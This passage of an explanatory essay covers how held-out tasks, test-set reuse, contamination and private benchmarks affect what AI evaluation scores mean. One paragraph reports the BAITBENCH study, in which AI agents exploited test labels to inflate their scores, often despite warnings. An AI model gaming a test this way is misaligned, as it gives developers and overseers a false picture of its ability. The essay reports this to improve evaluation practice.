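| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels of a game about running to the right and jumping over obstacles, a larger and a smaller network both solved nearly every training level but failed a third of the new ones. The larger network almost closed this gap when trained on 4,000 levels, while the smaller one hadn't quite closed it at 16,000, so the number of levels required depends on the network as well as the game.

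It also varies a lot between games. In a maze game by the same team, the larger network with a memory added was trained on 32,000 mazes and still did 5.5 points worse on new mazes than on those it had trained on. The gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms, a network trained on 100 levels averaged a score of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

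These numbers are for levels of a single game, so they don't carry over directly to task-level splits. But if a network needs thousands of levels to learn one very simple game properly, sixty Atari games are probably too few to teach a network to play games in general.

### XLand: new games from familiar parts

DeepMind's researchers went on to generate the games as well as the levels. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A task in XLand combines a layout, a goal for each player, and the behavior of the other players. The goals are logical formulas. Each goal lists one or more options, and each option lists conditions $\phi_{ij}$ that are either true (1) or false (0), such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent cannot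 see me". In a state $s$, the player's reward is

$$r(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s),$$

so it gets a point at every moment when all the conditions of at least one option hold.

The final agent trained on 700,000 games. The team then tested it on games it had not trained on, including versions of Hide and Seek, Capture the Flag and Tag. It earned some reward on every evaluation task that a human could solve. That is an impressive range, but an agent could earn some reward by satisfying its goal for just one of a task's 900 time steps. Around half an hour of extra training on a new task often improved the agent's performance a great deal, so it had not been playing these games as well as it could.

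The held-out games were also only partly new to the agent. In Hide and Seek, the seeker's only goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is to avoid being seen. The agent had already practiced hundreds of thousands of goals about seeing, holding and standing near things, with the same controls and physics, so only the combination was new. The developers also knew these games, since they give Hide and Seek as an example of what their language of goals can express. In Chollet's terms, the agent showed system-centric generalization, and the test was not designed to show the developer-aware kind.

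### Language tasks

Language tasks are much harder to tell apart than Atari games, because two sets of questions can test the same skill under different names and in different formats. Researchers who began holding out language tasks in 2021 therefore had to group similar tasks before dividing them into tuning and test sets.

Qinyuan Ye, Bill Yuchen Lin and Xiang Ren collected 160 language tasks for a benchmark called CrossFit and divided them in eight ways. One division was random, with 120 tasks for training, 20 for development and 20 for testing. Four others each held out a whole type of task, such as natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The remaining three used the same test tasks, which all involved sorting texts into categories, and varied only whether the model trained on other sorting tasks, no sorting tasks, or a mixture.

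The model got a few worked examples of each test task, and training on the other tasks generally helped it learn from them. When the test tasks were classification tasks, it made little difference whether the training tasks were also classification tasks. This suggests that the categories people use to group tasks may not match how learning transfers between tasks, which is a problem for researchers who use those categories to separate tuning tasks from test tasks.

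Google researchers gave their FLAN model only instructions for the test tasks, with no examples. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters. To test the model on one cluster, they trained it to follow instructions using tasks from the others. They also left out clusters that looked too similar to the test cluster, such as paraphrase detection when the test was natural language inference. The resulting model, with 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. With models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training made results on held-out clusters worse.

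BigScience, an open collaboration, held out four types of task when tuning T0: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a story or sentence, and telling apart the senses of a word. A T0 model with 11 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets.

In these experiments, "unseen" meant only that a task was absent from the instruction training. The task could still have occurred in the web text used to pretrain each model. Since then, collections of training instructions have grown to well over a thousand tasks and now include many that FLAN and T0 held out. Commercial developers also draw on their users' requests, which cover nearly every kind of task.

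A type of task is also harder to keep out of training data than a particular question. A developer can search for a question's exact wording and delete it, but a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another has no fixed wording, and people do it in logic textbooks, court judgments and arguments on internet forums. It would therefore be hard to name a common type of language task that is surely new to today's models, and a tester who needs one probably has to invent it.

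### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Researchers working on agents have shifted their attention from types of question to the environments where an agent acts, which are easier for testers to control. Examples from 2025 and 2026 include the browser and office tasks that Vattikonda and colleagues held out and the visual environments in *Gym-V*.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox of tools for looking up places and doing calculations, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 6,050 examples until it did very well there. Then they tested it on 880 examples with parts of the setting changed. They renamed tools with random strings, changed the label "arguments" in the tool-call format to "args", and made tools return errors or nothing. They also rewrote the description of a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 so that it multiplied by 0.1. In the tests least like the training examples, they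 moved a whole problem to a different subject but kept its logical structure.

The researchers trained one copy of the model by imitation and another by trial and error, and both performed worse when the setting changed. The imitating copy tended to reuse names and sequences of steps it had memorized. The other handled new meanings better but was bad at recognizing when a task had become impossible. A single score on a set of held-out environments would not have distinguished these failures. Changing parts of the setting separately takes more work, but it lets the developer see what the agent had been relying on.

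### Five ways to draw the line

Most of these splits follow one of five designs. If the test is otherwise sound, a good score supports a different claim under each design.

| How the testers draw the line | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| At random, task by task | The system does about as well on the rest of the collection |
| By cluster | It can do a type of task that its tuning left out |
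| By domain | It still works in a new setting, such as another hospital |
| By date | It can do tasks that people wrote after its training ended |
| By generated variation | It can handle other cases that the same generator produces |

**Random splits** are the easiest to defend statistically, since Hoeffding's bound assumes random draws. Their weakness is that collections contain relatives. Suppose that CrossFit's 160 tasks came in 40 families of four closely related tasks, and that 120 tasks went into training at random. The chance that a given test task had no relative in training would be

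$$\frac{39}{159}\cdot\frac{38}{158}\cdot\frac{37}{157} \approx 0.014,$$

so nearly 99% of test tasks would have at least one. The score would then mostly reflect how well the system handles close relatives of familiar tasks. With a small test set, chance can also produce a lopsided one. The organizers of the 2014 video game competition assigned their 30 games to the three sets by hand for this reason, spreading features such as enemies and scoring systems evenly, so that the test games contained no feature that designers hadn't already met.

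Splitting by cluster keeps tasks related to the test tasks out of the tuning set, if the tasks have been sorted correctly. FLAN's researchers had to judge whether paraphrase tasks were too closely related to inference tasks, and another team might have decided differently. There are also few clusters. Even if T0's four held-out types had been a random sample of all types of language task, Hoeffding's bound would give a margin of ±68 points for the average score over types, which provides almost no information.

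A split by **domain** keeps the task the same and changes where the material comes from. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods for handling this change in image recognition. One of its datasets has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a system might train on three of these styles and be tested on the fourth. When they tuned every method with equal care, none clearly beat ordinary training. They also stressed that a style is no longer held out if a developer uses scores on it to choose a method's settings.

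WILDS, a collection of datasets released the same year, tests models on shifts between training and test data that arise in practice. In one dataset, a model looks for tumors in images of tissue. A standard model was right about 93% of the time on new images from the hospitals it had trained on, and about 70% of the time on images from a new hospital. The task was the same at every hospital, so a good score at the new one would not have shown that the model could do other tasks. The result also comes from only one held-out hospital, so it may not hold at others.

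Splitting tasks by **date** takes the least work and is the easiest method to check. The test of 16 models on 99 recent programming problems used this method. But a new problem may still be familiar, because people who write programming puzzles often reuse ideas from many earlier ones. If the website's problems have also become harder over the years, a lower score on recent ones may reflect their difficulty and be mistaken for a failure to generalize. The cutoff date also becomes outdated, because the next model's training data will extend past it.

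**Generated variation** provides unlimited new material, but a program produces all of it, and a system can learn patterns specific to that program. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so testing on new levels can't show whether a network has learned to look for coins or to run to the right. To find out, the tester would have to change the generator to put the coin somewhere else.

Testers can combine these designs, for example by generating variations within held-out clusters. They can also make the test tasks unlike the public ones. The makers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, did this with its private set.

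### When the tuning tasks teach nothing useful

Test tasks can also differ too much from the tuning tasks to show whether a system can learn. In the 2018 learning track of the video game competition, for example, the organizers gave designers two levels of each of three games and kept three more levels hidden. In one game, a standard learning program scored 61.5 on the first hidden level, which closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) report in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* that even the best entrants in this track did no better than random play on hidden levels.

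But two levels may not contain what a player needs to know. Balla and colleagues point out that in Missile Command, another game in the collection, the first two levels have only red missiles, while later levels add faster blue ones. If a program has never encountered a blue missile, its failure to stop one doesn't show that it is bad at learning. In Zelda, a game with several kinds of enemy, programs trained on the first two levels scored poorly and never won, while programs trained on the first and fourth completed levels consistently.

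*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, starts from the problem of how closely training and test tasks should be related. An improvement may be memorization if the tasks are nearly identical, but if they are unrelated, the experience may be of no use, and a lack of improvement is weak evidence about the ability to learn. Many tests of self-improving agents split an existing set of tasks in two without checking what the parts share. Zhou and colleagues describe some newer ones that do check. EvoAgentBench has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks, with a check that the training tasks support a procedure each test task needs. SkillFlow arranges 166 tasks in 20 families of similar workflows.

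GDPevo links its training tasks to its test tasks through shared rules. It has 240 tasks in 24 groups of ten, and each group is set in one simulated business, such as a company with a customer database. For each group, an automated pipeline writes a set of small house rules that no model could know from its general training, such as which customers get priority, whom to exclude, or when an invoice expires. Each of the group's five training tasks reveals some of the rules, and the five test tasks use the same rules in new combinations. One test task might need both the priority rule and the exclusion rule, although no training task used them together. An agent can solve the test tasks if it has worked out the rules, but not by memorizing the answers to the training tasks.

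In the most successful setup, the agent studies the five training tasks with their correct answers and writes notes, and a fresh copy of the agent then attempts the test tasks with those notes. Accuracy rose by 16.4 points from 50.6% for Opus 4.8, by 15.1 points from 49.4% for GPT-5.5, and by 5.2 points from 43.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview. A model given all the hidden rules, along with the training tasks and their answers, scored 91.6%.

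That last number is what makes a failure informative. It shows that the rules are enough to solve most of the test tasks, so an agent that falls short after training has probably failed to work out the rules or to apply them. Opus 4.8 closed about 40% of the distance between its starting score and the ceiling, GPT-5.5 about 36% and DeepSeek about 11%. (The ceiling comes from one informed model, and DeepSeek might not reach it even with the rules in hand.)

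The size of these gains should be interpreted with care, though, because the pipeline selected for it. The pipeline kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent running on GPT-5.5 scored roughly 40 to 60% without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points after studying the answers, and still ended below 80%. GPT-5.5's gain of 15 points is therefore close to what the selection would produce anyway, and the selection also explains part of its shortfall from 91.6%. Differences between agents and between ways of training them are more informative than the size of any one gain.

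The team also tested the agent on tasks unrelated to its training. They took one group of tasks each from customer management, finance and ERP (software for running a company's operations), trained the agent on one group and tested it on the other two. When the agent had studied correct answers, it scored lower than with no training in five of the six pairings, and training on finance lowered its ERP score by 5.0 points. Yet in all three cases, the same training raised its score on new tasks from the group it had studied. With only five test tasks per group, this is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because the agent had learned one company's rules and applied them at another company, where they were wrong. A tester who saw only the second company's scores might have concluded that the agent couldn't learn.

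## How does a held-out set lose its value?

A score on a held-out set is good evidence only if the developers knew nothing about the test when they built the system, and this rarely stays true. People copy test questions onto websites that later become training data, and testers have to show their questions to somebody's model to use them. Even if no questions leak, developers can learn about a test from their earlier systems' scores on it.

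### What a score gives away

Suppose a team is building a puzzle-solving program, and a tester scores it on 100 private tasks. The team adds a rule, the score rises from 40 to 41, and they keep the rule. They add another, the score falls to 39, and they remove it. A change of one or two tasks is weak evidence about either rule. But after several hundred such decisions, the program contains the rules that happened to help on these 100 tasks, and it will probably do worse on 100 new ones. *Adaptive reuse* is this practice of testing repeatedly on one held-out set and using earlier scores to guide later designs.

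As Hardt and Recht point out, this breaks the usual statistical guarantee. If the developers design all $k$ models before testing any of them on $n$ items, Hoeffding's bound puts every score within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$.

If they instead see each score before designing the next model, the guarantee has to cover every model that the scores might have led to. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count the possibilities. A test of $n$ items has $n+1$ possible scores, so the first score could lead to $n+1$ different second models, the first two scores to $(n+1)^2$ different third models, and so on. Nobody needs to see the test to write out this enormous list, so Hoeffding's bound applies to everything on it, and the margin becomes roughly

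$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a test of 100 tasks at 95% confidence, the two formulas give these margins, in percentage points:

| Systems tested | All designed in advance | Each designed after seeing earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±14 | ±14 |
| 2 | ±15 | ±20 |
| 5 | ±16 | ±33 |
| 10 | ±17 | ±48 |
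| 20 | ±18 | ±68 |
| 10,000 | ±25 | no guarantee |

The original version of Chollet's puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, had 100 private tasks, which stayed the same from 2019. ARC Prize (2024), the organization that runs the contests, put the total number of submissions at around 10,000 and acknowledged some risk of overfitting. Even if the teams had designed every one of those submissions before the first test, the margin would have been ±25 points, so the best score of 55.5% would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 81%. In fact teams saw their scores and responded to them, and with that kind of feedback the guaranteed margin passes 100 points by the 44th submission. (The figure of 10,000 is only an order of magnitude, since the 2024 contest alone had 17,789 entries, but using the larger number changes ±25 only to ±26.)

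Even without a guarantee, much of the rise in the best private score, from 33% at the start of the 2024 contest to 55.5%, was probably real. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team that scored 55.5% retrained its model on the examples in each puzzle. Another team using the same general method scored 47.5% on a different set of 100 unpublished tasks.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues used one set of 120 tasks for the scores that teams see during a contest and another 120 for the final result. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly recommends keeping several test sets and reusing each as a validation set after a round of testing. This prevents teams from using feedback to tune their systems to the final test, but 120 tasks are still too few to measure scores precisely. If 1,000 teams enter, a margin of error that covers all their final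 scores at once is ±21 percentage points.

### Scoring well without reading the questions

Someone can deliberately produce the kind of error that the $\sqrt{k/n}$ formula allows for. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard that uses only the scores. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, the attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of those sets. The kept sets are right slightly more often than chance, and voting combines their slight advantages. The combined answers should score about 61%. The best single set would score only about 53%, which is the kind of luck that the first formula allows for.

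Blum and Hardt ran the attack on simulated data with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attack raised the leaderboard score, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

An honest analyst can do something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 measurements per case and labels that were random coin flips. The analyst picked the 500 measurements most closely correlated with the label in the training data, after checking that each correlation also appeared in the held-out data, and combined them into a simple vote. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data but 50% on fresh data, because the seemingly careful check had already used the held-out cases to choose the measurements.

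### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defense is to release less information. Their method, called the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The tester keeps a record of the best score announced so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the tester scores it privately.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the tester announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
4. Otherwise the tester just repeats the old record.

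A developer who tries fifty small changes, none of which improves the score by a full step, learns only that none did. Since scores can't go above 100%, the record can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions arrive. This cuts the number of possible histories from about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ to at most $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$. With a well-chosen step, the error in the announced record is at most of the order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, even if the developer is trying to cheat. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is what a leaderboard needs, so developers don't get an accurate score for every failed attempt.

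With 50,000 test items and 10,000 submissions, the margin would be about ±1 point if everyone designed their systems in advance. With the Ladder and full feedback, it is about ±10 points, and with ordinary reporting there is no guarantee. For a test of 100 tasks with 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's margin is more than ±85 points, so the proof is of no practical use to testers who hold out whole tasks.

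The Ladder may still help more than the proof suggests. One version chooses its own step size, announcing a new score only if it beats the record by about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a real contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 submissions. The rankings hardly changed, which shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but this contest had little overfitting to prevent.

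### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues let developers use the training data freely but give them access to the held-out data only through an algorithm, Thresholdout. When a developer submits a system, the algorithm compares the system's average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiments), it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget $B$. It also adds noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out its exact value. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores.

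The guarantee is that, until then, all the answers to $m$ queries are within $\tau$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\beta$, provided that the number of held-out items is at least of the order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}.$$

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size $n$ of the held-out set. Only the systems that overfit count toward a stricter limit, which can grow almost as fast as $n^2$. The proof uses *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. The noise added to each answer makes that answer almost equally likely whether or not a particular item is in the held-out set, so a developer can't learn enough about individual items to fit them.

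The constants in the proof are so large that, with 10,000 queries and a tolerance of ±10 points, it requires around two million held-out items for each unit of budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than the proof allows, and the algorithm still prevented the false 63%.

It would probably work poorly for held-out tasks, for a different reason. The budget lasts only if most systems score about the same on both sets. That is a reasonable expectation when both sets contain examples of the same task, but systems usually do better on the tasks they were tuned on than on new ones, so almost every submission would use up some of the budget.

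### Why reuse has done less damage than feared

Most testers use neither method. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt note that ordinary reporting remains widespread and argue that it would be much less useful if the worst case were typical.

Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on a rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on a rebuilt version of ImageNet's. The obvious possible cause was a decade of tuning on the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point.

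To find out whether adaptation or harder images caused the drop, the researchers compared models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test, so they should have lost more on the new one if adaptation were the cause, but they lost less. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet with about 1.1. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method that doesn't use a deep neural network fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. When the researchers chose the easiest of their candidate images for the new ImageNet test, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from slightly harder images.

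The contest website Kaggle offers a cleaner test because it splits each contest's test data at random, so the two parts should be about equally difficult. It shows scores on one part during the contest and uses the other for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found that they were usually very close. In the four largest contests scored on accuracy, even among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. The gaps were larger than chance would predict, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change the conclusions.

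A more recent study of automatic tuning, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), found no loss from tuning too long on the validation data in about 60% of searches. This is less reassuring, since the other 40% or so had some loss.

Several things probably explain why the worst case is rare:

- **Models make similar mistakes.** Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing many similar models offers fewer chances for a lucky score.
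- **Guessing is harder with many possible answers.** ImageNet has 1,000 categories, which weakens the voting attack. Feldman and colleagues' best attack gained only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions, although it started from a good model and concentrated on the most likely labels. ARC answers are whole grids of colored squares, so random guessing would get nowhere.
- **Developers ignore small changes.** Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only when a new system clearly beats the old one are, in effect, running the Ladder on themselves.

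These findings carry over poorly to held-out tasks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, and the contests with large gaps mostly had tiny test sets or splits that weren't properly random. One had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Likewise, a set of 100 held-out tasks is small however many questions each task contains, and there is little evidence that adaptive reuse is harmless at that size.

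The evidence is also about human developers, and AI agents now do some of the tuning. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, data-modeling jobs with a built-in way to inflate the public test score. In one job, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could reliably beat 50% only by fitting the particular test labels. AI judges concluded that agents did this in 16.3% of runs. That count is lenient, because agents often used the test labels to compare candidate solutions, and the judges allowed this if the final solution didn't benefit. Agents cheated far more often when the training and test data overlapped, at 72.5% when test cases had near-duplicates in training and 82.5% when both sets contained cases from the same sources. Warning agents against such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from about 60% to 54%.

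### Copies, paraphrases and release notes

The overlap in those last two tasks is a small-scale version of *contamination*, the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a system's training data. Contamination can do more damage than leaked scores because a model can memorize a question and its answer from a single copy.

When developers delete training text that matches the wording of a test question, they miss reworded or translated copies. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions, and its scores on several benchmarks rose to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Filters can also miss datasets built from a benchmark and discussions that reveal an answer without repeating the question.

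One alternative is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the scores. In the best-known example, GSM1k from 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 school math problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word also tended to drop further. School math is now too easy to separate strong models, but the design is still useful. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, a lower score on the new set could just mean that its questions are harder, so the drops should be compared across models. If some models show no drop, harder questions are a poor explanation for the drops in others.

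More recently, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified failed for two reasons at once. It consists of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. The model has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

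Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes because, for instance, they required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The flawed problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that knew nothing about the hidden tests would have had trouble scoring much above 84%.

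GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called "edit_only". The bug report didn't clearly ask for it, but the model recalled in its written reasoning that the option had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which matches the public release notes. A training-data filter that looked only for copies of the test problems would have kept those notes, and a developer who had followed the project for years might have remembered the same thing.

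OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized material, with up to 15 attempts per problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a problem and its fix. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the material. It doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result, because measuring that would require a version of the same model trained without the material.

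Flawed tests lower scores while memorized fixes raise them, so a score of 80% could reflect different mixtures of skill and recall. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorization. OpenAI also called for more tests that experts write privately.

### Who holds the questions

Private questions are useful only if testers can give them to a model without revealing them. ARC Prize uses two levels of secrecy. Its fully private tasks stay on a machine without internet access, and contestants submit their programs to run there. Its semi-private tasks are also unpublished, but the tester sends them to commercial models through an API, so each company receives the full questions on its servers. The company doesn't receive the official answers, but for many kinds of question its staff or a stronger model could work them out. It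 can promise to delete the questions, but outsiders can't easily check that it has.

Keeping test questions more secret limits which systems they can be used to test. In 2024, programs run on the fully private set had one modest graphics chip for twelve hours, worth about $10 of computing, while entrants on the semi-private set could spend up to $10,000 on API calls. More importantly, companies won't hand over the weights of their best models to run on someone else's machine, so the fully private set couldn't be used to test the systems that people most wanted to know about.

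Chollet and colleagues also ran each entry on 400 public tasks to look for overfitting on the semi-private set, and treated a gap of more than 10 points between the two scores as a warning. One entry scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks and 62.8% on the public ones, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. But six of the seven listed entries did worse on the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize suspected that the two sets weren't equally hard, which outsiders can't check without seeing the tasks.

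The dispute over FrontierMath was about a company's access to the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced this set of unpublished, very difficult math problems in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding the solutions to about 50 of them as a check.

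No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company that promises not to train on the problems can still use its models' scores to choose between versions, prompts and settings if it can run the test whenever it likes. This is adaptive reuse, and it can happen without any outsider counting the attempts. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. This result doesn't resolve the matter, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

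A tester could avoid this kind of dispute by owning the questions and paying for them independently, but good questions are expensive, and the companies being tested have the most money. Keeping questions private also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone could read the problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet establishing what was wrong with them still took at least six engineers per problem. If a private test has similar flaws, outsiders see only a score that has stopped rising. Testers can let independent reviewers read the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old questions once they have replacements. Publishing lets everyone check past scores, but those questions can't be used again.

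Researchers have also looked for ways to test a private model on private questions without either side revealing its material to the other. In 2024, Tanmay Rajore and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, built a system called TRUCE that does this. One of its options uses a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The company and the tester first check cryptographic proof of which program the enclave is running. The company then sends in its model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted, and the program releases only the score. Using the enclave slowed testing very little. In another option, the two sides compute the score jointly on scrambled data, which removes the need to trust the hardware but takes much more computing.

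Enclaves require trust in the chip makers and in whoever has the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so it matters a lot whether the server is in the company's own building.

If only a score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the model's answers to check whether it used a shortcut or whether a question was faulty. Releasing the answers to a reviewer would help, but answers often reveal a lot about the questions. An enclave also doesn't prevent adaptive reuse. A company that can submit one version after another and see each score will gradually fit its system to questions it has never read, so the tester still has to limit the number of submissions or how much each score reveals.

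## Can developers prepare for tasks they have never seen?

A developer who has never seen a test's questions usually still knows what kind of questions they are. If the test consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the developer can train a model on a hundred thousand others. *Training on the test task* means preparing a system for the type of task in a test without using the test items. It breaks no rules, and a filter that searches training data for copied questions won't detect it. It is mostly a problem when people compare scores, because one model may have had far more practice than another.

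### Equal practice for every model

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They tested more than fifty openly available language models on MMLU and on the school math problems of GSM8K, and fitted each model's accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computing used to train the model, $c_e$ is the amount at which more computing starts to help, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computing. This advantage was large on both tests.

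Before testing, the team then trained every model further on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models caught up with the newer ones, and $\theta$ was no longer distinguishable from zero. Models that used more computing still scored higher, so the practice hadn't removed all differences between models. The researchers also reproduced the gap using only older models, by giving the practice to some of them and not others. The difference between the two groups was much the same as the original gap between newer and older models.

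Part of what newer models had learned was how to take exams that ask for a letter as the answer, as MMLU does. On two other sets of questions, they had no clear advantage over older models when the testers compared how probable each model found the full text of each answer. When the testers rewrote the same questions so that the model had to reply with a letter, the newer models pulled ahead.

Practice also weakened the evidence for *emergence*, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models do no better than guessing on MMLU, and scores start to rise only beyond a certain amount of computing. When all models had the same practice, much smaller ones beat guessing and scores rose more gradually.

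Giving models equal practice before a test is a fair way to rank them, but it is nearly the opposite of holding a task out, because it measures how well they do after training for the test. It also requires access to the models' weights, or a company willing to train its own model further on the tester's data. Chollet designed ARC's tasks to be so different from one another that practice on some wouldn't help with the rest.

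### An ARC puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, and then one more grid without its partner. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and use it to produce the missing grid. In one task, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest of them. In another, the shapes might drop to the bottom of the grid. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colors, and the system gets two attempts.

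The tasks require no language and no facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as that an object stays the same object when it moves. Chollet and colleagues say the test's defining feature is that no one can prepare for any of its tasks in advance. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Developers can practice on the public tasks, but not on the semi-private or fully private ones. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this arrangement and the grid format but made the rules more complicated. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the first version.

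### Covering a format without a leak

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test, describes how a developer can get around this design without seeing any private tasks. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model, and can generate millions of puzzles this way.

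A rough calculation shows why that might be enough. Suppose that every ARC rule were a sequence of operations from a stock of 50, such as "keep the largest shape" or "reflect left to right". If there are $K$ possible rules and the developer generates $N$ tasks at random, the share of rules that never come up is about $e^{-N/K}$. There are 125,000 sequences of three operations, so a million tasks would miss only about 0.03% of them. Nearly every private task with a three-step rule would share that rule with a training task, even without a leak. There are 6.25 million sequences of four operations, and a million tasks would cover about 15% of them. But if a private task uses an operation that isn't in the stock, generating more tasks from the stock will never cover it.

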